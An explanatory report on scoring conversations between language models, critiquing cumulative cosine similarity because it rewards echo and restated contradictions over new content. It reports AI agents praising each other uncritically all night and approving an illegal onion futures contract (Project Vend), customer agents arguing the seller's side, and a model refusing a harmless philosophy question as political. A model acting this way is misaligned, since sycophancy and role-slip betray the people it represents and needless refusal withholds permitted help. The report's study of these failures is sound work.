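# Measuring constructive progress versus mere agreement in dialogues between language models

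## What is the difference between two models agreeing and two models getting somewhere?

Developers increasingly connect language models so that one model's output becomes another's input. Two models can negotiate a price, debate an answer or run a business this way, often without a person reading the conversation. Some of these conversations make progress, with each message adding a fact, a correction or a step of reasoning that the other model then uses. In others, the models restate and praise each other's messages until something stops them. Researchers have looked for automatic measures to distinguish the two kinds of conversation. Many of these measures are geometric. Software turns each message into a vector (a list of numbers), and a formula scores the conversation by how close together or far apart the vectors are.

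Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) documents a case of mutual praise between two agents (language models that can act through software tools). In the experiment, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let an agent named Claudius run small shops in Anthropic's offices. In the second phase they gave it a manager, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash. The CEO set sales targets, and Claudius reported to it over Slack. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had exchanged messages all night and had moved from business to "eternal transcendence". In one such exchange the CEO called $527 of business in just under 13 hours an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius repeated the CEO's phrases in capitals with check marks beside them.

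The CEO's management record was mixed. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. It refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of the CEO. The approval ratio alone doesn't prove that the CEO approved requests too easily, since eight in nine may have deserved it. But both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thought they shared many blind spots, so the CEO's approval was a weak check on Claudius's judgement. Firmer instructions eventually stopped the overnight talk.

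### How two models hold a conversation

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation. To make two models converse, a small program passes messages between them. It first gives each model a system prompt, which contains instructions that apply throughout the conversation. It then sends an opening message to one model, sends the reply and the conversation so far to the other, and alternates until the conversation reaches a set length or one model produces a stop signal.

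Furuya and Kitagawa (2025), in *The Geometry of Dialogue*, used a bare version of this arrangement. Both models received the same system prompt. The program picked one model at random to speak first and attributed to it a fixed opening message written by the experimenters. The conversation then ran for at most five exchanges, ending sooner if either model wrote "END DISCUSSION". Each exchange was two consecutive messages, one from each model.

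Commercial settings are more lopsided. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, paired customer agents with seller agents that booked hotel rooms, sold cars or supplied goods. Each agent had its own objectives and tools, which the other could not see. A hotel agent could look up its room inventory, for instance, but the customer agent saw only what the hotel agent wrote. An agent could use its tools and call its model several times before sending a message, and either agent could end the conversation. A transcript of their messages therefore leaves out much of the information each agent had.

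A person who talks to a model keeps correcting its course, often without noticing. When two models talk to each other, they have only their instructions to keep them on course. Shekkizhar and colleagues add that developers tune models to talk with people, and suggest that this tuning may make models too accommodating with each other.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts on similar subjects get nearby vectors. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, start with the simplest method based on this, counting a word's neighbours. In Wikipedia, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times and "computer" twice, while "digital" has "pie" nearby 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times. These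 counts form a crude vector for each word.

Modern embedding models learn their vectors and can process a whole message at once. Furuya and Kitagawa used one called multilingual-e5-large. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Multilingual-E5-base*, a smaller model in the same family turns any text into 768 numbers and ignores everything after the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The individual numbers have no readable meaning, and their values come from training on pairs of texts. The technical report *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) describes a first stage of training on a billion pairs, including titles with their articles, questions with their answers, and online comments with their replies. The method, contrastive training, pulls the vectors of paired texts together and pushes those of unpaired texts apart. If two texts have nearby vectors, that means roughly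 that they belong together, but a reply can belong with a comment while agreeing with it, disputing it or changing the subject slightly.

The usual way to measure nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the two vectors and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

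Suppose two messages had the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine similarity is therefore 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.04. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only direction affects the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 even though the second is twice as long. The vector (4, −3) is at a right angle to (3, 4) and scores 0, while (−3, −4) points the opposite way and scores −1. Using real counts for three neighbouring words, Jurafsky and Martin get a similarity of 0.996 between "information" and "digital" and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

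Cosine similarities between learned embeddings rarely cover that whole range. According to Hugging Face, the scores from this family of models cluster between about 0.7 and 1.0 because of a training setting, and users should rely on the order of the scores rather than their absolute size. A similarity of 0.85 between two messages is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated messages would score.

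### Agreement, echo, sycophancy and progress

Two models agree when they take the same stance on a claim, that is, when both affirm it or both deny it. An echo is a reply that restates the partner's message and adds nothing. One of the conversations that Furuya and Kitagawa print as a success comes close. One model proposes discussing the relationship between complex numbers and their arguments (the angles that help locate them on a plane). The other replies "That's a great question!" and remarks that the relationship between complex numbers and their arguments is fascinating. The printed reply breaks off there, and the rest may have done more. (Shekkizhar and colleagues use "echoing" for something different, an agent's slipping into its partner's role, as when a customer agent starts to write like the hotel.)

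Sycophancy concerns the reason for agreeing. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines it in general as excessive agreement or flattery to gain favour. In debates between models, the paper defines it as excessive alignment with others that puts harmony ahead of the agent's job in the debate. A debater's job includes keeping a correct answer when others dispute it, and a judge's includes not accepting an answer just because it reads well. This report uses "inter-agent sycophancy" to mean that a model gives way to or praises another model regardless of whether the other is right.

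The word "regardless" matters because a sycophantic model sometimes gives way to a partner who is right. Yao and colleagues classify the state of a debate by its answers, as unanimous and correct, unanimous and wrong, or divided, with or without a correct answer among them. This works well for quiz questions with an answer key. But a model that checked its partner's argument and one that would have accepted any argument can both end in unanimous, correct agreement, and the difference between them shows only when the partner is wrong.

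In Project Vend, an employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor the CEO agent saw a problem. The CEO called the price lock "Brilliant" and wrote up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the January price was higher or lower. Then another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and the CEO cancelled the plan. The agents had agreed on the plan before anyone asked whether it was legal, so their agreement had taken the place of an inquiry. Once the agents knew about the law, agreeing to cancel settled the matter because there was nothing left to decide.

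The episode also shows what a good measure would have to detect. A conversation makes constructive progress to the extent that the partners add new, relevant and sound content and then use it. The CEO's contract terms were new and relevant, and Claudius raised no objection to them, but they were unsound. The employee's remark about the law met every criterion. If the CEO had thanked the employee and signed anyway, the remark would still have been true, but the conversation would have made no progress because nobody would have used it. Agreement is not part of the definition, so two models that begin by disputing a whole plan and end by disputing a single delivery date have made progress, even though they still disagree.

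### Three kinds of talk in the classroom

Teachers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed, because children working on a task in groups may talk busily and learn little from each other. Neil Mercer, a British researcher on classroom language, distinguished three kinds of talk. In disputational talk, speakers disagree and decide separately, trading assertions and counter-assertions with few attempts to pool what they know. In cumulative talk, they build uncritically on each other's contributions by repeating, confirming and elaborating. In exploratory talk, which the educationist Douglas Barnes had described in the 1970s, they challenge each other's suggestions constructively, giving reasons and offering alternatives, so that the group can weigh an idea before accepting it.

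In *Ways of orientating to the minds of others*, part of the book *Words and Minds*, Mercer calls the three categories idealizations and notes that even a short stretch of dialogue may mix them. They serve as models to compare with real conversations.

Held up against the overnight messages in the shop, the cumulative model fits best, and it fits better than "echo" does. The agents did not only repeat themselves. They added metrics, a count of continents and a tally of notes, each taking the previous message as settled and enlarging on it. A measure that looks only for repetition could miss talk of this sort, because cumulative talk does produce new material. What it lacks is any test of that material. (Mercer's "cumulative" has nothing to do with cumulative similarity, the running total of cosines that Furuya and Kitagawa used as a score.)

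Rewarding models for disagreeing risks producing disputational talk instead of progress. Furuya and Kitagawa tried to keep their models from flattering each other by telling them to be "as negative or critical as possible" while staying logical and showing evidence for their reasoning. Asking for evidence encourages exploratory talk, but if a model follows only the instruction to be negative, the result could as easily be a string of objections that neither side answers.

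### Who needs a measure

People who run agents need a way to tell progress from agreement because they can't read everything. Anthropic's staff discovered the transcendence messages after they had gone on for a night, and businesses have since given agents more to do. Fortune (2026) reported on a café where Andon Labs put a lead agent in charge of sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. The lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said the arrangement had no human decision-makers. Whoever oversees such a system needs an alarm that goes off during the conversation and works without an answer key.

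Checking whether the task was completed is not enough, because an agent can slip out of its role and still complete it. About 93% of the sales conversations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied ended in a completed transaction. The researchers looked for agents slipping out of their roles only in those conversations, and found many cases. A customer agent that had begun to argue the hotel's side still booked a room, perhaps on worse terms than its owner would have wanted. The study covered more than 2,500 conversations. The researchers reviewed 150 by hand and used an automatic judge for the rest.

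Developers who train models to work together need a stricter measure, because training scores each conversation and adjusts the models to raise that score. If praise and restatement also raise the score, training will produce more of them.

A buyer choosing a team from ten models has 45 possible pairs to consider, and often knows little about how the models were built or what data they were trained on. Furuya and Kitagawa proposed letting the models talk in pairs, scoring each conversation by the similarity of its messages, and forming teams from the pairs that scored well. This is less demanding than monitoring, since the measure only has to rank pairs after the fact. But they recognized that a pair of models might score well by simply agreeing with each other, and called for geometric measures of "constructive progress" instead.

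## How does cumulative embedding similarity score a conversation?

Furuya and Kitagawa, at Hitachi, wanted to build teams of models without inside knowledge of them. Tests can reveal each model's strengths, but a new kind of problem has no test yet. Earlier methods split the task into roles and chose a model for each. Furuya and Kitagawa instead started with the models and looked for those that talked well together. They measured this by cumulative similarity, which is the sum, over a conversation, of the cosine similarity between the two messages in each exchange.

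### The argument from common ground

The choice rests on two assumptions. The first is that constructive dialogue stays within "a coherent semantic space", so its messages lie close together when embedded. The second is that models with similar characteristics, such as training data or architecture, are more likely to have such dialogues.

Both assumptions draw on the idea of common ground from the psychology of language. *Memory and Common Ground Processes in Language Use* (Brown-Schmidt and Duff, 2016), which Furuya and Kitagawa cite, describes common ground as the information that partners in a conversation mutually know, which serves as a backdrop for what they say. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of two pianists, who must both have the same Mozart duet in mind before they can coordinate anything else. Furuya and Kitagawa reason that a productive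 discussion builds on shared context and stays on its subject, while partners with different backgrounds misunderstand each other and drift off topic. They treat similarity between models as the counterpart of common ground, on the theory that a model can better interpret the output of a model like itself. The messages of a well-matched pair should therefore follow a denser, less scattered path through embedding space than those of a badly matched pair.

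This is partly reasonable, since a reply on an unrelated subject seldom helps anyone. But Clark and Schaefer (1989) write in *Contributing to Discourse* that most theories of discourse assume participants start from some common ground and try to add to it. If Ann tells Bob that she is leaving, and Bob understands her, that fact becomes part of their common ground. Closeness between messages is, at best, evidence that partners share a starting point, while constructive progress depends on what they add to it.

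Closeness is also a poor guide to whether partners have understood each other, because listeners can repeat a speaker's words both when they understand and when they do not. In one of the recorded conversations that Clark and Brennan discuss, a speaker reads out part of a book's identification number, "F six two", and the listener repeats it to confirm it. In another, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she answers "have a car?" because she has not understood him. Clark and Schaefer describe a man who asks how much Norman "gets off" and learns that it is only Friday and Monday. They point out that an answer of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have revealed a misunderstanding, although it too is a reply to a question about how much Norman gets.

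The second assumption stretches the idea further. Two models trained on the same text may hold much of the same information, but common ground requires each partner to take the other to have it, and people establish that by talking. Experiments with newer models suggest that shared training can make messages similar without this process. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one describes an abstract shape and the other picks it out from a board of 20. Human pairs playing this game gradually replace long descriptions with labels of their own, such as "the batman". The researchers also made artificial pairs by matching descriptions of the same shape from speakers in different conversations. Those speakers had no shared history, so any overlap in their wording must come from something other than talking to each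 other.

Among people, about one turn in five contained wording that both partners used, and the odds of this were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among GPT-5 agents, 97.9% of turns in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial pairs contained shared wording. The agents' turns averaged about 59 tokens, against about 7 for people, which made some overlap nearly inevitable. They still picked the right shape in 95% of rounds, so they did not need human-like common ground to succeed at this game. Wang and colleagues tested one model and counted shared words instead of comparing embeddings, but cosine similarity has the same problem. Two models can produce similar messages because each would have described the thing that way to anyone.

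Stable wording does not guarantee improvement either. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), one partner described 12 baskets in order so that the other could arrange the same baskets to match, and each pair repeated the task for four rounds. The 32 human pairs gained about four percentage points of accuracy per round, while the 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 agents, which ran with reasoning switched off, lost about five. In both groups, the proportion of words that a description kept from the previous round stayed roughly level. The human pairs used about 75 fewer words with each round, while the word count of the AI pairs showed no reliable trend.

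### Scoring the conversations

Furuya and Kitagawa used ten small open models, each with at most about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Five were general-purpose models, three with seven or eight billion parameters and two with one billion or fewer. Of the rest, two specialised in mathematics and three in medicine. Each of the 45 pairs talked in the setup described earlier. The system prompt included instructions to offer criticism, to avoid repeating points, and to write the stop phrase if the models had exhausted the available information or the conversation became unclear, inappropriate or unproductive.

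The opening message invited the other model to propose a question that could start a deep discussion. One version left the topic open, a second specified mathematics and a third medicine. Each pair held five conversations per version, for a total of 225 per version, and the researchers averaged each pair's five scores.

To score a conversation, they passed every message through the embedding model multilingual-e5-large and computed

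r = cos(f(u₁), f(u₂)) + cos(f(u₃), f(u₄)) + … + cos(f(u₂ₖ₋₁), f(u₂ₖ))

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the messages in order, f(u) is the embedding of message u, and k is the number of exchanges. A final message without a partner does not count. If five exchanges had similarities of 0.84, 0.88, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.87, the score would be 4.35. If one of the models had written the stop phrase after the third exchange, the score would be 2.58.

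The first term of the sum is unlike the others because the experimenters wrote u₁, which is a stock invitation. The term measures how similar the second model's reply is to that invitation, so it doesn't measure how the first model talks.

The sum also skips every second reply. It compares message 1 with message 2 and message 3 with message 4, but never message 2 with message 3. In both conversations that Furuya and Kitagawa print, the third message is the crucial one. In the conversation about complex numbers, it is the reply that begins "That's a great question!", and the sum never compares it with that question. In the other, the same mathematics model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, talks to gemma-3-1b-it, one of the two smallest models. The Gemma model asks how anyone could prove that mathematical reality exists apart from human interpretation, and Qwen2-Math replies in the third message that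 it cannot discuss political matters. This looks more like a misplaced refusal than a mismatch between fields of knowledge, which is how Furuya and Kitagawa present it. The refusal can lower the score only through its distance from the Gemma model's next message.

A conversation's length affects its score more than is obvious from the formula, because cosines from this family of embedding models cluster between about 0.7 and 1.0. In the forum thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, the user GiliGold compared "I just love fruit" with a sentence written to have nothing in common with it and got 0.756. A sentence about company profits and one about painting on canvas got 0.748. Five exchanges of such unrelated sentences would score about 3.75. Three exchanges cannot score more than 3, even if each reply repeats the message before it word for word, and four would need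 an average similarity of nearly 0.94 to reach 3.75.

Using a mean would remove this advantage. So, in part, would rescaling the cosines. In the same thread a respondent offered a formula that spreads the scores between about −1 and 1:

new score = 2 × (old score − 0.85) / 0.3

This rescaling doesn't change the ranking when a search engine orders documents by a single cosine, because a higher old score always gives a higher new one. But it can change which of two conversations has the higher sum. Five exchanges at 0.75 originally total 3.75, more than the 3 from three exchanges at 1.0. After rescaling, each 0.75 becomes −0.67, so the five total about −3.3, while the three still total 3. Adding up the raw values therefore relies on their absolute size, which users are told to disregard.

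Long conversations may deserve some of their higher scores, because the prompt told models to stop when the conversation broke down. But it also told them to stop when they had nothing left to say, and a pair that settles a question in two exchanges scores lower than a pair that discusses it for five without settling it. Furuya and Kitagawa do not report how long the conversations lasted, so it is unclear how much of each score came from similarity and how much from length.

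### Turning scores into teams

Furuya and Kitagawa turn the averaged scores into a network they call a language model graph. Each model is a point, and a line joins two models if their score is at least the median of all the scores. With 45 pairs and no ties, that gives 23 lines, each weighted by the pair's score.

A standard procedure called the Louvain method then divides the network into communities. It starts with each model in its own community and moves models one at a time into neighbouring communities whenever this raises modularity. Modularity is the share of the total line weight that falls inside communities, minus the share that would fall there if the same models had their lines placed at random. When no single move raises modularity, the method treats each community as one point and repeats the process. Nobody has to choose the number of communities beforehand.

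When the models chose their own topic, they formed communities that mixed specialities. The division was clearer with the mathematics opening. One community contained both mathematics specialists, one of which is a Qwen model, and two general-purpose Qwen models. A second contained two of the medical models and two general-purpose ones, and a third contained the two Gemma models. With the medical opening, two of the three medical models were in a community with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. The third, BioMistral-7B, was in a different community, which Furuya and Kitagawa attribute to its weaker performance on medical questions.

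### How the teams performed

Furuya and Kitagawa tested the communities by giving their members exam questions. Each model answered alone, and the answer with the most votes became the team's answer. The mathematics average covers three exams from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests, along with a set of school word problems and a set of harder competition problems. One of the three MMLU exams is in physics. The medical average covers three MMLU exams and two sets of medical questions. Each reported score is an average over five trials.

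The comparison groups were teams picked by hand based on the models' known specialities, random teams of three, all ten models voting together, and the best single model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The single model answered each question ten times and submitted its most frequent answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best-scoring community for each opening.

| Opening and test | Community | Hand-picked team | Random trios | All ten models | Best single model |
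|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics opening, mathematics tests | 56.7 | 56.9 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 56.1 |
| Medical opening, medical tests | 73.8 | 76.4 | 60.7 | 70.1 | 67.1 |
| Open topic, all tests | 61.0 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 61.6 |

The community's strongest result was in medicine, where it beat random trios by 13.1 percentage points and the best single model by 6.7. The first figure is presumably the source of the "up to a 13% higher accuracy rate" in Hitachi's announcement of the technology, *Combining AI models to support rapid, high-quality decision-making and operational efficiency*. In mathematics, the community nearly matched the hand-picked team but beat the best single model, which was one of its own members, by only 0.6 points. With no set topic, the best community did about as well as all ten models voting together and slightly worse than one model asked ten times.

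Random trios were an easy baseline to beat. Furuya and Kitagawa drew five of the 120 possible trios from a pool that included two very small models and two medical models. The medical models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, because the prompt for step-by-step reasoning made their answers collapse. At least one of the two medical models appears in 64 of the 120 possible trios.

A buyer would also have difficulty using the method, because each opening produced three communities and the procedure does not rank them. On the mathematics tests, the communities from the mathematics opening scored 37.4, 56.7 and 41.3. With the open topic, the overall scores were 59.5, 61.0 and 37.2, the last from a "community" with a single member. To choose among them, the buyer would have to recognise the specialists by name or run a test, and the method was meant to make both unnecessary.

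Team size also differed, with four members in the mathematics community and only two in the hand-picked mathematics team. A two-member team ties whenever its members disagree, and the paper does not explain how ties were settled. Both medical teams had three members, so team size does not confound that comparison.

### What a vote can show about conversation

The models did not talk to each other after their conversations were used to pick the teams, so the test measured what each model knew and how its errors combined with those of its teammates. A team of specialists would do well on it even if its members could not hold a conversation.

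Voting can raise accuracy considerably without any discussion between models. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with several forms of debate, in which models see each other's answers and revise their own. The experiments used five copies of one model and seven sets of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a plain vote 76.9%. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

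Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a debater treats each answer it sees as one more piece of evidence. For example, a debater with three units of evidence for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. It then sees the answer of a peer with the same belief. The peer is right with probability 0.6, which raises the debater's belief in the right answer to 4/6, and wrong with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. Under these assumptions, debate changes individual beliefs but does not improve them on average. Real debaters can also weigh reasons, which this model leaves out, but the result shows why a team's success in a vote is weak evidence about the value of its conversation.

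The arithmetic of voting also gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. If three models each answer correctly 70% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority of them is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single model. Similar models tend towards the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In a collection of 349 models, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. In another collection, two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors, so choosing better models does not solve the problem.

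The communities did well despite this, probably because their models shared a specialisation. On a medical exam, three models specialised in medicine will usually beat a more varied trio that is not. The conversations seem to have identified the specialist models, at least once the opening message had set the topic, which is useful to a buyer who cannot see inside the models. This result supports the claim that cumulative similarity detects some likeness between models, whether in knowledge, family or phrasing habits. The experiment offers much less support for the claim that a high score indicates a good conversation, because nobody rated the conversations independently or checked whether talking improved an answer.

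The control that Wang and colleagues used would help separate the two claims. One could pair a message from one conversation about mathematics with a reply from a different conversation between the same two models, then compute their cosine similarity. If these mismatched pairs scored as high as the real ones, the measure would reflect how the models write about mathematics in general. If the real pairs scored higher, the difference would come from the models responding to each other.

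Hitachi plans to offer the technology to customers in fields including railways, energy, manufacturing and healthcare. Its announcement describes synergy between models partly as semantic coherence in their conversations, so the meaning of a high score will matter to people who never see those conversations. Furuya and Kitagawa are more cautious in their paper, acknowledging that the results may depend on the embedding model, the threshold and the community-detection method, and that they have not yet tried their teams in a debate. They also caution about models that "simply agree with each other" and admit that the definition of a "good" conversation needs more work. When a reply restates the partner's message, the embeddings of the two are very close, and the formula has no term for new content. The models are instructed to be critical, but this does not change how their conversations are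 scored. Furuya and Kitagawa think geometric measures of "constructive progress" could identify better teams.

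## Why does the score favour echo over new work?

The more new content a reply adds, the lower its cumulative similarity, even though the formula has no term for new content. A reply that only restates the partner's message has the highest possible cosine. This follows from the definition of cosine similarity, so it holds for any two dialogue models and any embedding model.

### What new content does to a cosine

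Let u be the embedding of one message, scaled to length 1. The embedding r of the reply is the sum of a part that lies along u and a part at a right angle to it:

r = a·u + b·n

Here n is another vector of length 1, at a right angle to u. The number a is the amount of the partner's message that the reply carries over, and b is the amount of anything else. The dot product of u and r is a, because u · u = 1 and u · n = 0. By Pythagoras's theorem, the length of r is √(a² + b²). Therefore

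cos(u, r) = a / √(a² + b²)

As long as a is positive, the cosine is 1 when b is 0 and less than 1 otherwise, so additions of this kind never raise the score. Suppose a reply carries over the whole message (a = 1). Adding a little (b = 0.1) barely lowers the cosine, to 0.995. The cosine falls to 0.894 if b = 0.5, and to 0.707 if the reply adds as much as it repeats (b = 1).

The result does not depend on the direction of n, so a correction that rescues a plan lowers the cosine as much as an irrelevant anecdote of the same size.

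A good embedding model places a paraphrase close to the original, so paraphrases score near the maximum. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had a model repeatedly paraphrase its own output. Successive versions became more similar and settled around one point in embedding space. Two models that kept paraphrasing each other's messages would come close to a perfect score.

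Calling n "new content" is a simplification, because in a real embedding the part at a right angle to u also reflects tone, format and word choice. The E5 models were also trained on question-answer pairs, so an informative answer may lie closer to its question than the derivation suggests. It still cannot score higher than a reply that repeats the question word for word.

### Four test dialogues

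Four invented dialogues show how this affects a whole conversation. Each has six messages, in three exchanges, and every message is a vector of length 1. The direction of the topic is t, and the directions of six different points about it are d₁ to d₆. All seven directions are at right angles to one another.

| Dialogue | Messages | Cosine in each exchange | Cumulative similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
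| Echo | All six are 0.8t + 0.6d₁ | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Contradiction | Two on-topic vectors alternate | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Building | 0.8t + 0.6d₁, then 0.8t + 0.6d₂, and so on to d₆ | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| Drift | Six off-topic vectors, all at right angles to one another | 0 | 0 |

In the echo dialogue, both speakers make the same point six times. In the building dialogue, each message makes a new point on the same topic. Any two of its messages share only the topic, so their cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

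The score correctly ranks drift last. But the dialogue that states one point six times comes first, and the one that goes through the same dispute three times comes second, both above the only dialogue in which the speakers add anything relevant.

The building dialogue may look too disconnected to count as progress, because its speakers never take up each other's points. Suppose each message also includes the partner's last point, as in 0.8t + 0.36d₁ + 0.48d₂, where d₁ is the partner's point and d₂ is the new one. The cosine in each exchange rises to 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.48, or about 0.81, and the total rises to 2.44, which is still well below the contradiction's score.

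### Why a contradiction scores so high

The speakers in the contradiction dialogue might be alternating between "X is safe" and "X is not safe". These sentences make opposite claims, but their vectors can be similar because they share their subject, their grammar and all their words except one. Suppose that 2.5% of each vector's squared length lies along a stance direction, pointing one way for "safe" and the other way for "not safe", and that the vectors are otherwise identical. Their cosine is then 0.975 − 0.025 = 0.95, only 0.05 lower than if the speakers had taken the same stance.

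Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, split cosine similarity into a part due to stance and values and a part due to everything else, such as style and wording. To find out which part dominates, they had GPT-4o rewrite statements from online public consultations, once reversing the opinion but keeping the wording, and once keeping the opinion but changing the wording. One participant had written that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The reversed version, which used "illegal" and "a place", had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, higher than the 0.82 for a paraphrase that called for secular legislation.

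Across 875 such sets, the embedding model e5-large-v2 placed the statement with the same opinion closer in 26.7% of cases, BGE-large in 6.3%, all-mpnet-base-v2 in 8.2% and sentence-T5-XL in 48.3%. Chance would give 50%. These sets were built to mislead. On real votes from the same kind of consultation, the embedding models did better, picking out the statement a participant preferred about 58% to 65% of the time. Blair and colleagues attribute most of that success to shared wording, because people who share an opinion often use similar words. A high score between two language models may likewise reflect wording that tends to come with agreement, rather than the agreement itself.

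Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a close relative of the model that Furuya and Kitagawa used. The sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with both a paraphrase and a negation of it. The other eight models in the comparison all gave the negation a higher cosine similarity than the paraphrase.

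Cao then used a program to negate sentences from a large set of pairs that people had rated for similarity. For each sentence, Cao compared its cosine similarity to its negation with its cosine similarity to the other sentence in the pair. Averaged over the models, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases where people had called the two sentences very dissimilar, and in almost a quarter of cases where they had called them very similar. Where people had called them roughly similar, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases, so the models in effect scored a denial as about as close as a loose paraphrase.

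The models do register negation to some extent. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms and offers three candidate paraphrases, multilingual-e5-large-instruct chose correctly 68.87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same weakness in pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", and trains embedding models on artificial examples of negation and hedging to reduce it.

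The problem is probably worse in long messages, because a single "not" is a smaller part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the cosine to 0.98.

Cumulative similarity therefore tracks shared subject and wording more closely than agreement. Furuya and Kitagawa told their models to be as negative as possible. If a pair obeyed by denying each other's claims in the same words, its score would barely drop.

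### Would an embedding that registers stance help?

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, trained embedding models to distinguish arguments for a claim from arguments against it. Before training, they gave each model a claim with an instruction such as "Find arguments supporting", and retrieved the arguments with the closest embeddings. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but on the wrong side. Deleting the stance word from the query barely changed the cosine similarities. Adding a second model that processes the query and the argument together, a common way to improve search results, reduced the error only to 38.5%.

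Training on pairs of opposed arguments cut the error to 2%. On another set of arguments, however, it raised the share of results with the right stance but the wrong claim from 5.6% to 12.9%. The trained models had begun to match words such as "supports" and "refutes" and give less weight to the subject. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse, and they reduced it by training on a more varied mix of examples.

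Cao used a method that takes less compute, without changing the embedding model. It gives more weight to the numbers in the vector that best separate paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, it raised multilingual-e5-large-instruct's score on the harder test from about 70% to 80%.

Either method would lower the score of the contradiction dialogue. If the cosine between its two messages fell from 0.95 to 0.50, its total would be 1.50, below the building dialogue's 1.92. But the echo dialogue would still score 3.00, and a well-founded objection would lose as many points as a stubborn denial. An embedding that captures stance would make cumulative similarity a better measure of agreement, but Furuya and Kitagawa were already worried that the score rewarded agreement.

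### Length can hide the fault

The four totals compare conversations of equal length. In Furuya and Kitagawa's experiment, a conversation could end early, and a longer one could make up for a lower cosine. Five building exchanges score 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, which is more than three exchanges of perfect echo score (3) but less than four do (4). To score higher, the building pair needs more than 1 / 0.64, or about 1.56, times as many exchanges as the echoing pair.

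Which pair scores higher then depends on how well each follows the instruction to stop. An echoing pair that ignores the instruction scores the full 5, while one that says after three exchanges that it has nothing to add scores 3. A building pair that settles its question in two exchanges and stops scores 1.28, less than half the score for three exchanges of echo.

Taking the mean instead of the sum gives the four dialogues scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.64 and 0 at any length, which makes the preference for echo clear.

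### The narrow cone

In the test dialogues, unrelated messages have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings seldom behave this way because they tend to crowd into a small part of the space, a property called anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes the shape as a narrow cone set off from the origin, which makes any two vectors look close. GPT-2, an early language model not trained to compare texts, is an extreme case. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found that two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996 in GPT-2's vectors.

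When all the cosines fall in a narrow, high range, their sum behaves like a count of exchanges. Suppose every cosine lies between 0.80 and 0.95. A conversation of five exchanges then scores at least 4.00, and one of four scores at most 3.80, so the longer conversation always scores higher. Among conversations of these two lengths, similarity affects the ranking only between those of the same length.

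The range documented for multilingual-e5-large is wider than this. The model's official description, as reproduced by the hosting company DeepInfra, gives about 0.7 to 1.0, the same as the page for the smaller model. With that range, four exchanges of perfect echo (4.0) can still score higher than five of the least similar kind (3.5). But replies on a shared subject probably fall only in the upper part of the range, which would bring the totals closer to a count of exchanges.

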